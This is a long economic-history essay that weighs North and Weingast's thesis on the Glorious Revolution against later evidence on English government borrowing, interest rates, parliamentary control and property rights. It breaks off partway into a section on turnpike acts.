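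North and Weingast acknowledged that the settlement did not create a true separation of powers. Its designers worried much more about restraining the Crown than about protecting it from Parliament. When the Crown grew weaker in the later eighteenth century, the checks on Parliament weakened too. Even so, they thought the system had balanced power for well over sixty years.

### The growth of government borrowing

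North and Weingast looked for evidence mainly in how much the government could borrow. They collected the following figures from several sources and warned that the figures show only the general trend, though those after 1688 are the most reliable.

| Year | Government spending (£ million) | Government debt (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1618 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Mid-1630s | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1688 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
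| 1695 | 6.2 | 8.4 |
| 1697 | 7.9 | 16.7 |
| 1700 | 3.2 | 14.2 |
| 1714 | 6.2 | 36.2 |
| 1720 | 6.0 | 54.0 |
| 1740 | 6.2 | 47.4 |
| 1750 | 7.2 | 78.0 |

In 1688 the government's debt was 2 or 3 per cent of national output. Nine years later it was about 40 per cent, and by 1720 it roughly equalled a year's output. Prices rose by a little over 20 per cent between 1690 and 1710 and then fell again, so the government did not use inflation to reduce the real value of this debt much, which would have been another way of confiscating from lenders.

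Interest rates fell over the same period. On the eve of the Revolution the Crown could borrow only small amounts for short periods, at rates between 6 and 30 per cent, while Holland was borrowing £5 million long term at 4 per cent. North and Weingast listed these long-term loans, among others:

| Date of loan act | Sum | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| January 1693 | £723,394 | 14% |
| March 1694 | £1,000,000 | 14% |
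| March 1694 | £1,200,000 | 8% |
| April 1697 | £1,400,000 | 6.3% |
| July 1698 | £2,000,000 | 8% |
| March 1707 | £1,155,000 | 6.25% |
| July 1721 | £500,000 | 5% |
| March 1728 | £1,750,000 | 4% |
| May 1731 | £800,000 | 3% |
| June 1739 | £300,000 | 3% |

A lower interest rate let the government borrow much more against the same taxes. A tax that raised £100,000 a year could pay the interest on about £714,000 at 14 per cent, or on more than £3.3 million at 3 per cent.

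After 1688, the government borrowed more at lower interest rates. If lenders had remained as cautious as before, it would have had to offer them higher rates to borrow more. North and Weingast therefore inferred that lenders had become more willing to lend because they thought the government less likely to break its promises. They agreed that underlying economic conditions contributed to the growth of the debt, but did not think these could explain why it grew so much so quickly.

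The sums are better evidence of a sudden change than the rates are. The debt grew almost seventeenfold in nine years, but the rate took nearly four decades to reach 3 per cent, and in 1698 it was no lower than the Bank had charged in 1694. Lenders may have needed time to learn whether the new institutions would last, as North and Weingast suggested. But two loans authorised in March 1694 paid 14 and 8 per cent under the same constitution, so the rates must also have depended on something besides trust in the government, such as the terms of each loan. (Later researchers have tested the interest-rate evidence in more detail.)

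### Private lending and banks

North and Weingast wanted to show that all private property had become safer, but government debt was only part of the evidence for that. They had too little data on the whole economy for a strong test, so they looked at private finance.

North and Weingast reported that trade in short-dated securities, one part of the London market, averaged £300,000 a year in the early 1690s, £3.4 million ten years later, and £11 million by the early 1710s. Growth slowed after the South Sea Bubble crash of 1720, but the market remained far larger than before the Revolution. London had about 25 banks by the 1720s and 30 by 1750. The Bank of England had £1.3 million in notes in circulation in 1698 and £4.7 million in the early 1730s. Over the same period, its customers' balances grew from £100,000 to £2.2 million.

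Savers also seem to have become more willing to trust banks with their money. One historian wrote that they were less concerned than their fathers to keep coin and plate in safes or buried in their orchards. Private interest rates roughly followed the government's, though North and Weingast admitted that there were few figures for the early eighteenth century and almost none for the years before the Revolution.

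Private finance could have grown even if property in general had become no safer. As North and Weingast explained, government bonds were easy to resell, so savers and banks could hold them as a reserve and lend more to private borrowers. Hodgson argues that property in England had been fairly secure for centuries and that the growth of finance encouraged people to use it as collateral. In London, where the government borrowed, the number of banks grew early in the eighteenth century. Outside London there were only about a dozen banks in 1750, more than sixty years after the Revolution, but 370 in 1800.

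### What would have happened without the Revolution

North and Weingast could not establish what would have happened to England had the Stuarts stayed in power because, they wrote, there was neither a definitive theory of economic growth nor enough evidence. They thought it plausible that the common law and long-standing English property rights would eventually have forced the Crown to govern responsibly. The economy had been fairly robust, especially at the local level, despite the Stuarts' confiscations.

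North and Weingast knew that historians had recently raised their estimates of French economic performance. If France, under an absolute monarchy, had done almost as well as England, the English settlement might not have mattered much for growth. They replied that England's ability to borrow had let it defeat France in two major wars. By 1765 France was close to bankruptcy, while England was about to industrialise.

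But winning wars doesn't necessarily make a country's people richer. North and Weingast cited work by the economic historian Jeffrey Williamson, which they called controversial, suggesting that British growth accelerated only after the long series of wars with France had ended. They suggested that Britain had financed its wars by consuming and investing less. On that view, lenders' trust made the state much stronger, but for several generations some of the money they lent went to armies when it might have been invested in workshops.

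North and Weingast claimed that a modern economy requires, among other things, secure contracts between strangers over long periods and distances, and that the growth of financial markets shows England had met this condition. They thought other forces might have led to the same result under the Stuarts, but more slowly and probably less decisively. They based this on how suddenly borrowing had grown. The timing suggests that something important changed around 1688, but England acquired a new king, new alliances, a major war and a new constitutional settlement within about a year, and the timing alone cannot separate their effects.

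## Did lenders trust the new regime?

Lenders who fear default demand higher interest rates, so rates can help separate the effect of the new constitution from the effects of the new king, his alliances and his war. If the settlement made the government's promises more believable, its interest rate should soon have fallen relative to the rates safe borrowers paid. Economic historians have collected rates from government accounts, bank ledgers and the City of London's own books. Their results conflict, partly because some of the rates reflect more than trust.

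### What the first loans cost

The interest rates in North and Weingast's list of government loans fall from 14 per cent in January 1693 to 3 per cent in the 1730s. The 14 per cent loans are not directly comparable with the later ones. Much of the early long-term debt consisted of annuities with no principal to repay (Velde 2025, *Britain's Debt Restructuring, 1717–22*). The lender handed over a sum and received a fixed amount each year for a set term or for somebody's lifetime, so each payment returned some of the lender's own money along with the interest.

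The £1 million that the government borrowed at 14 per cent in March 1694 came from a lottery, the Million Adventure, which Murphy describes in *Lotteries in the 1690s*. The government sold 100,000 tickets at £10 each. Of these, 2,500 won prizes of between £10 and £1,000 a year for sixteen years, and each of the other tickets, known as blanks, paid £1 a year until 1710. At 14 per cent, the government owed the ticket holders £140,000 a year between them, but it never had to give them back their million. The true rate *r* is the one at which the sixteen payments are worth what the public lent:

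140,000 × (1 − (1 + *r*)^−16) / *r* = 1,000,000.

The answer is about 11.6 per cent. In the first year, roughly £116,000 of the £140,000 was interest and £24,000 was repayment.

The January 1693 loan paid a 14 per cent annuity for as long as a given person lived, so the true interest rate depended on when that person died. It was 6.6 per cent if death came after ten yearly payments and 12.7 per cent after twenty.

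In the same month as the lottery, Parliament authorised the loan of £1.2 million from the future Bank of England at 8 per cent. Econlib's *The History of the English Debt* adds an allowance of £4,000 a year for management, which brings the cost to 8.3 per cent. The two loans of March 1694 therefore differed in cost by about three percentage points, not six. The Bank's valuable privileges probably account for much of that gap because, as Velde points out, the lenders accepted less than the market rate in return for becoming its shareholders.

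People also bought and sold the blank tickets, which paid £1 a year for sixteen years. Between May and November 1694 the tickets cost about £7, so a buyer would earn about 12 per cent a year. Five years after the settlement, people who could choose whether to buy Parliament's debt still wanted a high return.

The next large fall on the list, to 6.3 per cent on a loan of £1.4 million in April 1697, involved few willing lenders. The loan was the Malt Lottery, whose failure is the subject of *Learning by doing* (2013). The public bought 1,763 of the 140,000 tickets at £10 each, for a total of less than £18,000. The Exchequer, the government's treasury, paid out the rest as if they were cash. According to *Learning by doing*, the expected return was only 3.91 per cent, the repayment dates were uncertain and other investments paid better. The government had also fallen behind on payments for the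 Million Adventure. Charles Montagu, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, wrote that he had always been "fearfull of the success of a new Lottery" while holders of the old tickets went unpaid.

The corrected list still shows a large fall in rates between the 1690s and the 1730s, but it gives little evidence that they fell soon after the Revolution.

### Four decades of high rates

Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, tracked the cost of British government debt from 1690 to 1790. They found that interest rates remained high and volatile for four decades after the Revolution, partly because of wars and political instability. British rates also moved with Dutch rates. If both fell for the same reasons, such as a growing supply of savings, the English constitution can explain at most the part of the British fall that Dutch rates did not share.

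Sussman and Yafeh also found that Britain did not borrow more cheaply than European states that protected property less. Spain, for example, could borrow on good terms in Amsterdam. They concluded that financial markets do not reward institutional reform in the short run.

Their measure divides the interest the government paid in a year by the debt it owed, which gives an average rate. An old loan stays in this average until the government pays it off or its term ends, so the average may remain high after new lenders have become more trusting. Payments on the Million Adventure, for example, continued until 1710 whatever rate new lenders were asking. The measure therefore shows what the debt cost better than it shows when lenders' opinions changed. But North and Weingast's own list shows that new loans didn't become cheap quickly either.

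### The City of London before the Revolution

The Corporation of London, which governed the City, began borrowing from individuals in 1638, with no security except its reputation. Its account books up to 1683 record 2,184 loans from 1,203 people, totalling almost £920,000. The median loan was £200, and widows and unmarried women provided about a fifth of the money. The interest rate the City paid fell by almost half before the Revolution.

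| Year | Average rate the City paid | Legal maximum on private loans |
|---|---|---|
| 1640 | 7.5% | 8% |
| 1651 | 6% | 6%, cut from 8% that year |
| 1665 | About 5% | 6% |
| 1672 | 6% | 6% |
| 1681 | 4% | 6% |
| 1682 | 5% | 6% |

The City's rate moved almost one for one with the rate the province of Holland paid, and by 1681 the two were equal. Part of the improvement came from growth in the City's debt. With more bonds in circulation, lenders who needed money could sell theirs more easily, which seems to have narrowed the gap between London and Amsterdam rates by about one percentage point.

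These accounts rule out the simplest story, that credit was expensive under the Stuarts and became cheap because of the Revolution. The government did not match the City's 4 per cent until the 1720s. But the accounts do not show that lenders trusted the king. A small group of wealthy merchants governed the City, and some of them lent it their own money. The aldermen, who made up its executive, provided 9 per cent of all it borrowed. North and Weingast would expect such a borrower to pay less than a king, because some of the people who decided whether to repay were also lenders.

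Lenders could also misjudge risk. In 1683, two years after borrowing at 4 per cent, the City of London stopped paying interest on £617,192 of debt. The main cause seems to have been the cost of rebuilding after the Great Fire of 1666. A few months later Charles II suspended the City's privileges. Parliament restored them after the Revolution and gave the City tax revenue to pay its creditors.

### Rates on private loans and land

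North and Weingast claimed that all private property had become safer, not just government debt. If owners fear confiscation, buyers pay less for land that yields the same rent. A farm with a rent of £50 that sells for £1,000 gives a return of 5 per cent. If fear of seizure cuts its price to £800, the return rises to 6.25 per cent. So if the revolution made property safer, it should have raised the price of land and lowered the return on it.

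The economic historian Gregory Clark looked for a fall in returns after the Revolution in *The Political Foundations of Modern Economic Growth* (1996). Quinn, in *The Glorious Revolution of 1688*, reports that rates based on English property rents show no effect from the Revolution. Perhaps landowners had not much feared the Stuarts, or perhaps heavy government borrowing raised returns while greater security lowered them. Either way, Clark's evidence does not show the general gain that North and Weingast expected.

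Quinn (2001), in *The Glorious Revolution's Effect on English Private Finance*, studied lending by Child's Bank in London between 1680 and 1705. The bank's interest rates averaged 4.55 per cent in 1680–89 and then rose. Quinn suggests that during the war years of 1690–97 the government took savings that private borrowers would otherwise have used. After the peace the government borrowed less, but he thinks the new regime encouraged more people to seek loans.

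A high interest rate on private loans can be a good or a bad sign. Rates rise when people feel safe enough to borrow and build workshops, but also when the government takes money that would have built them. To know which happened, we would need to know whether total business investment grew, and Quinn says nobody has managed to measure that.

Another London bank's ledgers cast doubt on using private rates in this way at all. In *Private borrowing during the financial revolution*, Temin and Voth examined loans by Hoare's Bank in the early eighteenth century. The law limited interest on private loans to 6 per cent until 1714 and 5 per cent afterwards, and a lender who charged more risked a fine of three times the loan. Almost every interest-bearing loan in the ledgers was at the legal maximum, and when Parliament cut the maximum by a point, Hoare's rate fell by almost exactly a point. Across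 487 loans, Temin and Voth found no reliable relation between Hoare's rate and the rate at which the government borrowed.

Since Hoare's could not charge a risky borrower more, it refused to lend to most people and lent heavily to clients it knew. In 1705–09 its twenty largest borrowers received 69 per cent of the money it lent. If Hoare's had become more or less confident that property was safe, it would have changed whom it lent to but kept the same rate. Child's rates in the 1680s were below the legal maximum, so they could rise, but the law could have hidden part of the increase.

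North and Weingast took the 1714 cut in the legal maximum interest rate as a sign that market rates had fallen. Temin and Voth argue that the cut sharply reduced the number of private clients a bank could profitably serve, and that the state stood to gain as a large borrower. According to its title, the act would not prejudice "Parliamentary Securities", meaning loans to the government. Parliament could thus make its own borrowing easier by changing the terms of private loans, without breaking any promise to its own creditors.

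### The Stop of the Exchequer

A default by Charles II makes it possible to compare the same debt under both regimes, which is the best way to isolate the effect of the constitution.

By 1671 Charles II had committed all his income to regular spending and interest, and Parliament would not give him more. He had secretly agreed to join Louis XIV of France in a war against the Dutch, in return for French money. In January 1672, to free cash for the fleet, he stopped paying many of his debts, which became known as the *Stop of the Exchequer*. Quinn notes that Charles singled out a few bankers to take the loss. They had lent him their depositors' money, and later assigned £767,000 of the unpaid debt to individual depositors, in amounts averaging £475.

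The government began paying interest again in 1677, at 6 per cent, but lenders were not reassured. The debt sold so cheaply that buyers could expect a return of about 15 per cent, while the City was borrowing at 6 per cent or less. London's savers therefore considered the king a far worse risk than the City. A general shortage of savings cannot explain the gap, since both borrowed in the same market.

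*The Stop of the Exchequer and the Secondary Market for English Sovereign Debt* (Li, 2019) tracks the current yield on this debt from 1677 to 1705. Current yield is the yearly interest divided by the market price, so it falls when buyers will pay more for the same interest. Holders went unpaid for years, and the new regime did not hurry to help them. But when Parliament authorised payment to resume, the yield fell below its level when Charles was paying, and it soon matched the return on other investments.

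This is stronger evidence for North and Weingast's argument than their own list of loans, because the same debt was backed first by a king's promise and then by Parliament's. Buyers had been much less impressed when payments resumed under Charles, which suggests they were not simply welcoming any resumption. Li concludes that the constitutional change did make the government more credible, though the creditors had to wait a long time to benefit.

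### War and the chance of a Stuart return

In the 1690s, even a lender who fully trusted William and Parliament could lose his money if James II came back. James was in France with the support of Louis XIV, and he might refuse to repay loans for the war that had kept him out.

Suppose a safe one-year loan pays 5 per cent, and lenders think there is a 5 per cent chance that the Stuarts will return within the year and repay nothing. To expect the same return, they need £1.05/0.95, or about £1.105, for every pound lent, so the government must pay about 10.5 per cent even if it would never break its own promises. If the chance of a Stuart return falls to 1 per cent, the rate falls to about 6.1 per cent, but neither rate shows whether William's government is more honest than Charles's.

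The end of the war with France in 1697 helps to test this explanation. During the war, by Quinn's calculation, the government paid about four percentage points more than private borrowers. Between 1698 and 1705 it paid slightly less than they did. Those years include the beginning of the next war with France, so peace alone cannot explain the change. But private rates had risen, which would also have narrowed the gap.

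Share prices moved in the same direction. Wells and Wills (2000), in *Revolution, Restoration, and Debt Repudiation*, studied the share prices of companies that held large amounts of government debt, such as the Bank of England and the East India Company. According to Quinn's summary, prices rose greatly with the Treaty of Ryswick, which ended the war in 1697 and left William and the constitution in place. They fell in 1708, when James II's son tried to invade Scotland, but soon recovered most of the loss.

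These studies suggest that lenders charged high rates in the 1690s more because they feared the new regime would fall than because they feared it would default. The rates are therefore weaker evidence against North and Weingast's argument. But a constitution can reassure lenders only as long as they expect it to last, and that depended partly on armies, French policy and the health of the royal family.

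### How willingly people lent

North and Weingast's supporters can also answer that the government borrowed far more after 1688, whatever interest rate it paid. By 1697 it owed £16.7 million by North and Weingast's figures, or £21.5 million by Econlib's.

But long-term lending by willing investors made up only a small part of the increase. Murphy puts the government's long-term borrowing between 1693 and 1698 at £6.9 million. Excluding the £1.4 million of Malt Lottery tickets and the £2 million that the New East India Company lent in 1698 leaves £3.5 million that the public had lent by the end of 1697, about a fifth of the debt at that date. That was still more than three times the whole debt of 1688. Most of the rest of the 1697 debt must have been short-term, a kind of borrowing English governments had long used.

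The government relied on more than Parliament's backing to sustain its credit. In 1696–97 it issued Exchequer bills, a new kind of short-term government debt. According to Graham, who studied how the bills circulated, the government pressed major officials and contractors to support them and secretly paid others to maintain the pretence that they were trading at face value.

The Revolution also gave the government much more money to repay its loans. Its revenue rose from £2.9 million in 1688 to £6.5 million in 1716–17. Temin and Voth note that P. G. M. Dickson, the historian who called these changes a financial revolution, attributed them to the government's ability to tax effectively. A lender might lend more to a borrower whose income has doubled without thinking him any more honest. North and Weingast could reply that Parliament granted the taxes because it could now control how the king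 spent them. If so, the constitution did help the government borrow, but partly by raising its income and not only by reducing lenders' fear of confiscation.

By 1695 the government was paying less than it owed on the Million Adventure, and by 1697 a group of ticket holders put the shortfall at £240,000. They petitioned Parliament, arguing that the credit and honour of the nation were at stake. Payments resumed in 1698, after the war ended and another petition led to an act of Parliament.

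Murphy (2013), in *Demanding 'credible commitment'*, argues that pressure from investors helped make the government's promises believable. When default seemed possible, investors held the government to account in print and by direct action. In Murphy's words, commitment was "demanded from below" as well as created from above by the Revolution. *Questioning Credible Commitment* (2013), a volume edited by Coffman, Leonard and Neal, argues more broadly that several commitment mechanisms were necessary to convince creditors.

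The lottery had tens of thousands of ticket holders, who could not agree privately to cut off a defaulter's credit as Philip II's Genoese bankers had done. But Montagu's worry about the Malt Lottery suggests that they still had some power. People could see that old tickets were unpaid and decide not to buy new ones, so no organised boycott was needed. Getting the old tickets paid took peace as well as protests, and nobody can say whether the protests would have worked if the war had gone on.

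### Which party held power

Creditors had more influence when their political allies controlled Parliament. Stasavage (2007), in *Partisan politics and public debt*, argues that the government's credibility depended more directly on which party was in power than on the constitution. The Whigs, unlike their Tory opponents, had close ties to the government's creditors. Government borrowing costs and Bank of England share prices both show a break consistent with the start of Whig dominance in 1715, almost three decades after the Revolution.

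Around the same time, the war with France had ended in 1713, George I had succeeded peacefully in 1714, and a Stuart rising had failed in late 1715. Stasavage therefore compared three explanations for credibility and found that the size of the Whig majority in the Commons explained it better than either a single break in 1715 or political stability regardless of party.

In earlier work, Stasavage explained why a landowning majority might protect lenders. The Whigs were a coalition that took common positions on religion, foreign policy and finance, and their leaders had ways of making members vote together. Religious dissenters, for example, could support the creditors on debt and expect help against attacks on dissent in return. This explanation addresses a weakness in North and Weingast's account, which relied on landowners to protect lenders.

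North and Weingast thought promises became believable because several bodies had to agree before the government could break them. But Stasavage's evidence suggests that lenders trusted the government most when a single party had unchecked control of all those bodies. Creditors were then protected by that party's interests, which another majority might not have shared. The constitution still mattered because it gave Parliament the power over debt that the Whigs used, but it did not determine how Parliament would use that power.

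Velde doubts that the Whigs could be relied on. He sees little difference between the parties on fiscal policy and thinks the important division was between taxpayers and creditors. By 1716–17, interest and repayments took £4 million of the government's £6.5 million revenue. In 1715 the king urged strict observance of Parliament's engagements, and the Commons promised to maintain them. Neither repeated such a firm commitment in February 1717, when the king asked the Commons to reduce the debt. Archibald Hutcheson, a Whig member, later proposed paying off the whole debt with a single 10 per cent tax on all property, including the debt itself.

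The government wanted to replace annuities that it could not redeem early with debt that it could. It needed the holders' consent, because changing the terms without their consent would have been a default. In 1720, while its share price was soaring, the South Sea Company offered the holders shares in exchange for their annuities. The price then collapsed, and the former creditors were now shareholders in a company that owed the government a very large payment.

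They had agreed to the exchange, so Parliament could have insisted on the money without formally breaking a promise. Velde thinks this would count as a default unless one takes a narrowly legal view or believes that Parliament could side with taxpayers whenever it liked. Many people at the time did believe that no Parliament could bind a later one, even on debt. Dickson judged the episode the closest the English government came to repudiating its debt in the eighteenth century.

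Parliament at first kept part of the payment, then very reluctantly gave it all up in 1722. Creditors as a whole did not lose, but those who exchanged their annuities last did much worse than those who exchanged them first. Velde calculates that Parliament could have shared the losses more fairly, and he found no obvious political reason why it did not.

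## Did the law change, and was property safer?

Many people in the 1720s believed that no Parliament could bind a later one. If they were right, the settlement of 1689 could not make property safe just by declaring it safe. It had to change what kings and Parliaments could do, or what they stood to gain. North and Weingast thought it had changed both. Other scholars have since found precedents for most of the reforms North and Weingast listed, and some doubt that English landowners had much to fear from the Stuarts.

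### Precedents for the reforms

Pincus and Robinson (2011), in *What Really Happened During the Glorious Revolution?*, agree that the Revolution mattered a great deal, but they think this was because party ministries began to make policy in place of the king's private advisers and the Whigs dominated those ministries. In their view, the legal provisions of 1689 added very little. The table compares the reforms that North and Weingast emphasised with the precedents that Pincus and Robinson found.

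| Reform | Precedent |
|---|---|
| Parliament gains a permanent role | A fourteenth-century statute called for a parliament every year; the Declaration of Rights asked only for frequent ones |
| Parliament audits royal spending | Parliament provided for financial oversight in 1624 and 1644, and Charles II had to accept a commission of accounts in 1667 |
| The special royal courts disappear | Parliament abolished them in 1641 |
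| A king who misbehaves may lose his throne | Charles I lost his head in 1649 |

The only clearly new thing they found in the settlement was a ban on Catholics taking the throne, and they doubt the ban had much long-term effect on politics or the economy.

But practice changed a great deal. Parliament has met every year since 1689. Its sessions soon averaged 112 days, almost double the earlier figure, and between 1689 and 1714 an average session passed more than twice as many statutes as before. William also gave up powers that no new law had taken from him. In 1689 a judge ruled that only Parliament, not the king, could create monopolies over overseas trade. William took no action against the judge, although Charles II and James II had removed judges who displeased them.

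Pincus and Robinson attribute this to William's dependence on the Whigs. In their account, he wanted above all to stop Louis XIV, and only the Whigs would pay for a long war on land as well as at sea. The Tories preferred a short, cheap war to keep James out. William therefore accepted the terms of the Whigs, who wanted a strong state that they would run themselves. Pincus and Robinson do not think his character explains the change, since he was a Stuart on his mother's side and wanted a strong monarchy. They do not think war or lack of money explains it either, because Louis fought the same wars without giving up much authority, and William made himself poorer by agreeing to abolish the Hearth Tax, which had brought James £200,000 a year.

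They also reject North and Weingast's claim that government became more predictable. They count six failed rebellions between 1692 and 1722, as well as a civil war in 1715. When the Tories took office in 1710, Whig financiers refused to lend to them and set off an international financial crisis.

### Taxes, loans and ministers

Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, accepts that many of the rules were old, but argues that North and Weingast, like their critics, overlooked the most important new ones. These gave Parliament control over taxes, new borrowing and how the Crown used its power.

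The Bill of Rights, which put the Declaration of Rights into statute later in 1689, made it illegal to levy money "for longer time" than Parliament had granted. Parliament then kept its grants short. Charles II and James II had received the customs for life, but William received them for six months, then for another six months, and then for one, four and five years. Each time a grant was about to expire, he had to bargain or lose over a fifth of his revenue.

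Cox measured how much this weakened the king. If a ruler has permanent income *P* and further income *T* that Parliament can end in *n* years, and he discounts the future at a yearly rate *r*, the threat to end it is worth

*T*(1 + *r*)^−*n* / (*P* + *T*)

as a share of his annual revenue. William's income averaged about £2.9 million a year, of which Cox treats £0.69 million as permanent. Parliament could end the other £2.21 million within a year. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, that gives (2.21/1.1)/2.9, or 69 per cent. The figure for James II is 7 per cent.

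War taxes raise William's figure because nobody would have expected them to last. But if his total income had been only £1.9 million, as James's was, and his permanent income had been unchanged, the threat would still have been 58 per cent. Most of the difference therefore comes from the shorter grants.

Cox also went through the bills that granted the Crown money, to see how much borrowing Parliament authorised.

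| Years | Loans authorised per year, as a share of the Crown's annual income |
|---|---|
| 1672–84 | 5.1% |
| 1685–88 | 5.3% |
| 1688–90 | 74.8% |
| 1699–1700 | 46.4% |

The war with France had ended by 1699, so it cannot account for the whole increase. William resisted this control until 1693, when he badly needed money for the war and one of his grants of customs revenue was about to expire.

North and Weingast emphasised that the king could not default without Parliament's consent. Cox thinks such a veto over default is impossible whenever the tax behind a loan falls short. Suppose the interest is £100,000 and the tax brings in £80,000. Covering the other £20,000 requires a new tax, and either the king or Parliament can cause a default by refusing to approve it. But Parliament could stop the king from taking on debts that it did not mean to pay.

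The remaining change was *ministerial responsibility*. The king had to act on the advice of ministers, and Parliament could threaten to withhold money to force out a minister whose advice it disliked. This threat was easier to use than the older ones because a minister was easy to replace, while removing a king risked civil war and cutting off his money might leave an army stranded in Flanders. Cox therefore gives little weight to kings' fear of removal, one of North and Weingast's two reasons why kings kept to the settlement.

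Parliament also passed the first statutes that forbade the king to keep an army without its consent. These statutes could not stop soldiers, but a king who meant to crush Parliament would now have to break a well-known law early in his preparations, which would give his opponents more time to organise. A constitution helps the clothiers and landowners in Weingast's model in the same way.

### Law or party

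Part of this disagreement is about what counts as the settlement. Pincus and Robinson judge the documents of 1689, whereas Cox includes rules and habits that built up until 1706, and admits that including ministerial responsibility is unconventional. Knowing whether each practice survived the end of the war or a change of the party in power would help more than finding another medieval precedent, which would not settle the matter. A practice that depended on one party's programme should have lapsed when that party lost power.

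The short grants do well by that test. According to Cox, Whigs and Tories agreed on them at once, and neither party wavered afterwards. Parliament also went on authorising loans after the peace. The audits do worse, because they became much rarer after 1714, when the Whigs controlled both Parliament and the ministry and had little reason to investigate themselves. So Parliament's power over the king seems to have rested on rules that both parties wanted, while how it used that power depended on which party had the majority. Stasavage's work on the government's borrowing costs supports the same conclusion.

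A weakness of the test is that England had so little peace. Hodgson counts 45 years of war with at least one major power between 1688 and 1763. Kings at war needed money, so we have few chances to see whether a king who didn't need it would have respected the new rules.

### How safe property already was

Parliament's greater control over the king did not necessarily make private property safer. Cox thinks the Stuarts were mainly attacking Parliament's rights, and that they threatened private property mostly when it stood in the way. On this view, Charles II stopped paying his bankers in 1672 as part of a plan to escape Parliament's control over his finances. Pincus and Robinson largely agree that the Revolution did not change the security of property. They quote the Earl of Nottingham, who did not support the exiled Stuarts but wrote in about 1715 that, except in religion, James II had infringed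 his subjects' liberties and property as little as any king since the Norman Conquest.

Hodgson dates reasonably secure property to the thirteenth century, at least for the wealthy. Veitch's study of confiscation by medieval rulers includes only four English cases, all between 1290 and 1340, and they affected very few English owners. The Pastons, a landowning family in fifteenth-century Norfolk, left many letters about slow and corrupt lawsuits over their estates, but seizure by the king was not their main worry.

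Land, unlike silver, could not be hidden from a king, so if English kings rarely took private estates, either something restrained them or they did not want to. However, Henry VIII seized the lands of the monasteries between 1536 and 1541, which shows that an English king could take land on a huge scale if he chose owners with too few defenders.

Gregory Clark's study, which found no change in returns on land after 1688, fits Hodgson's account. Cox objects that Clark's figures came from the property of charities, which a greedy king would probably have seized last. He suggests looking instead at assets that depended directly on the government's permission, such as the right to build a toll road or make a river navigable. The Stuart kings had sold such rights in competition with Parliament, and could later grant a rival right to somebody else.

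In Cox's model, a builder earns nothing if the king fails to honour his right. Let *h* be the chance that the king honours it, *r* the interest on a safe investment, and √*c* the return on spending *c* on the road. The builder chooses *c* to maximise *h*√*c* − (1 + *r*)*c*, and the answer is

*c* = *h*² / (4(1 + *r*)²).

Investment therefore rises with the square of the builder's confidence, *h*. If *h* rises from 70 to 99 per cent, he spends twice as much. Bogart, whose figures Cox uses, found that builders completed about as much road and river work between 1695 and 1709 as in the 85 years before 1689. He also found that average investment from 1689 to 1749 was more than double the 1660–88 average.

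This is the best evidence that the Revolution made some kind of property safer. But builders may also have done more because permission had become easier to get. In the Restoration period, at most about 30 per cent of proposed laws passed. The share rose to 44 per cent in 1690–1700 and 59 per cent in 1701–15. Cox expected both effects, and the totals do not show how much each contributed.

### Land that owners could not sell

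Hodgson argues that the greater obstacle to growth was that many landowners could not sell or mortgage their land, even if it was safe from the king. Some land was under an *entail*, which kept an estate in the family, usually by passing it to the eldest son, whatever its present holder wanted. After the courts limited entails in 1614, families turned to *strict settlements*, which had much the same effect.

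*Property Rights and Parliament in Industrializing Britain* (Bogart and Richardson, 2010) cites estimates that range from a quarter to three quarters for the share of English land under strict settlement at the peak. The holder of such an estate was only a tenant for life. He could seldom sell or mortgage any of it, and he could not grant a lease that would outlast him. If he felled the old trees or dug for coal, his heirs could sue him for using up the estate. He could change the terms only when his heir turned 21 and agreed to the change, so a family might wait decades.

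Suppose a man's estate lies on a coal seam, and sinking a pit would cost £500 that he does not have. He cannot pledge the estate because his son's right to it is secure, so no bank will lend him the money. The coal stays in the ground even though no king threatens his property. Hodgson concludes that the problem was too many property rights over the same land, not too few.

*Institutions and Economic Growth in Historical Perspective* (Ogilvie and Carus, 2014) distinguishes three kinds of security. Security of *ownership* means that nobody can arbitrarily take an asset from you, security of *use* means that nobody can stop you from putting it to a new purpose, and security of *transfer* means that nobody can stop you from selling it. The man with the coal seam has the first but largely lacks the other two. Ogilvie and Carus think that English owners had secure rights of transfer from the eleventh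 century. That is hard to reconcile with the figures for settled land, unless the claim is that the courts would uphold a sale by anyone who was free to make one.

Hodgson also thinks the timing is evidence against 1688 as the turning point. Parliament reorganised land rights slowly until about 1750 and then much faster, mainly through acts that divided up shared village land or authorised works such as roads and canals. Entails and strict settlements declined slowly and steadily, well into the nineteenth century. Income per head grew by 0.67 per cent a year from 1700 to 1760, slightly less than in the previous half-century, and growth reached 1.46 per cent only in the last two decades of the eighteenth century.

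### What an annual Parliament could take

A Parliament that met every year had more opportunities to override owners than one that a king seldom called. The historian Julian Hoppit, whom Ogilvie and Carus quote, wrote that "despotic power was only available intermittently before 1688, but it was always available thereafter". The Bill of Rights did not limit the government's power to confiscate or require it to pay compensation.

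Hoppit collected cases in which Parliament used this power. Parliament let the builders of turnpikes (toll roads) and railways force landowners to sell, and let canal builders end other people's rights to water. Between 1750 and 1830 it passed over 5,200 acts of *enclosure*, which turned shared village land into private plots and covered about 21 per cent of England. In 1748 it abolished Scotland's heritable jurisdictions, which were courts and judicial offices that private families owned and could pass on like land.

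Taxes grew too. Ogilvie and Carus cite estimates that government spending was at most 1.2 to 2.4 per cent of national income under the early Stuarts, and that the state's share soon rose to between 8 and 10 per cent after 1688. Most of the money went on war. Parliament had consented to these taxes, but the great majority of taxpayers could not vote in parliamentary elections.

Ogilvie and Carus argue that growth benefits from *generalized* property rights, which anyone can buy. Most of the rights in Hoppit's list were *particularized*, meaning that only people of a certain birth or group could hold them, so Ogilvie and Carus do not conclude that insecure property was good for growth. A clan chief's court, for example, could pass only to his heir. In countries where families owned judgeships, the judges had a strong incentive to extract fees and bribes from the people before them. Abolishing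 rights like these does not give a clothier reason to fear for his own property.

The distinction explains why Parliament could abolish so much property without driving investors away. But a government can abuse it, because many rights look like privileges to people who do not have them. Only villagers could graze animals on a village common, so their right was particularized by this definition. Yet a poor family might depend on it. Jones (2013) observes in *Economics without history* that customary and public rights remained at risk after 1688. Merchants and great landowners had reason to feel safer than families who depended on a common.

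### How a turnpike act worked

Bogart and Richardson think Parliament helped the economy mainly by reorganising property rights that no longer suited people's plans. Families could ask for an estate act, which might let a landowner mortgage his land and mine the coal under it. A village could ask for an enclosure act, usually with the signatures of about four fifths of those who held rights there. A town that wanted a better road could ask for a turnpike act.

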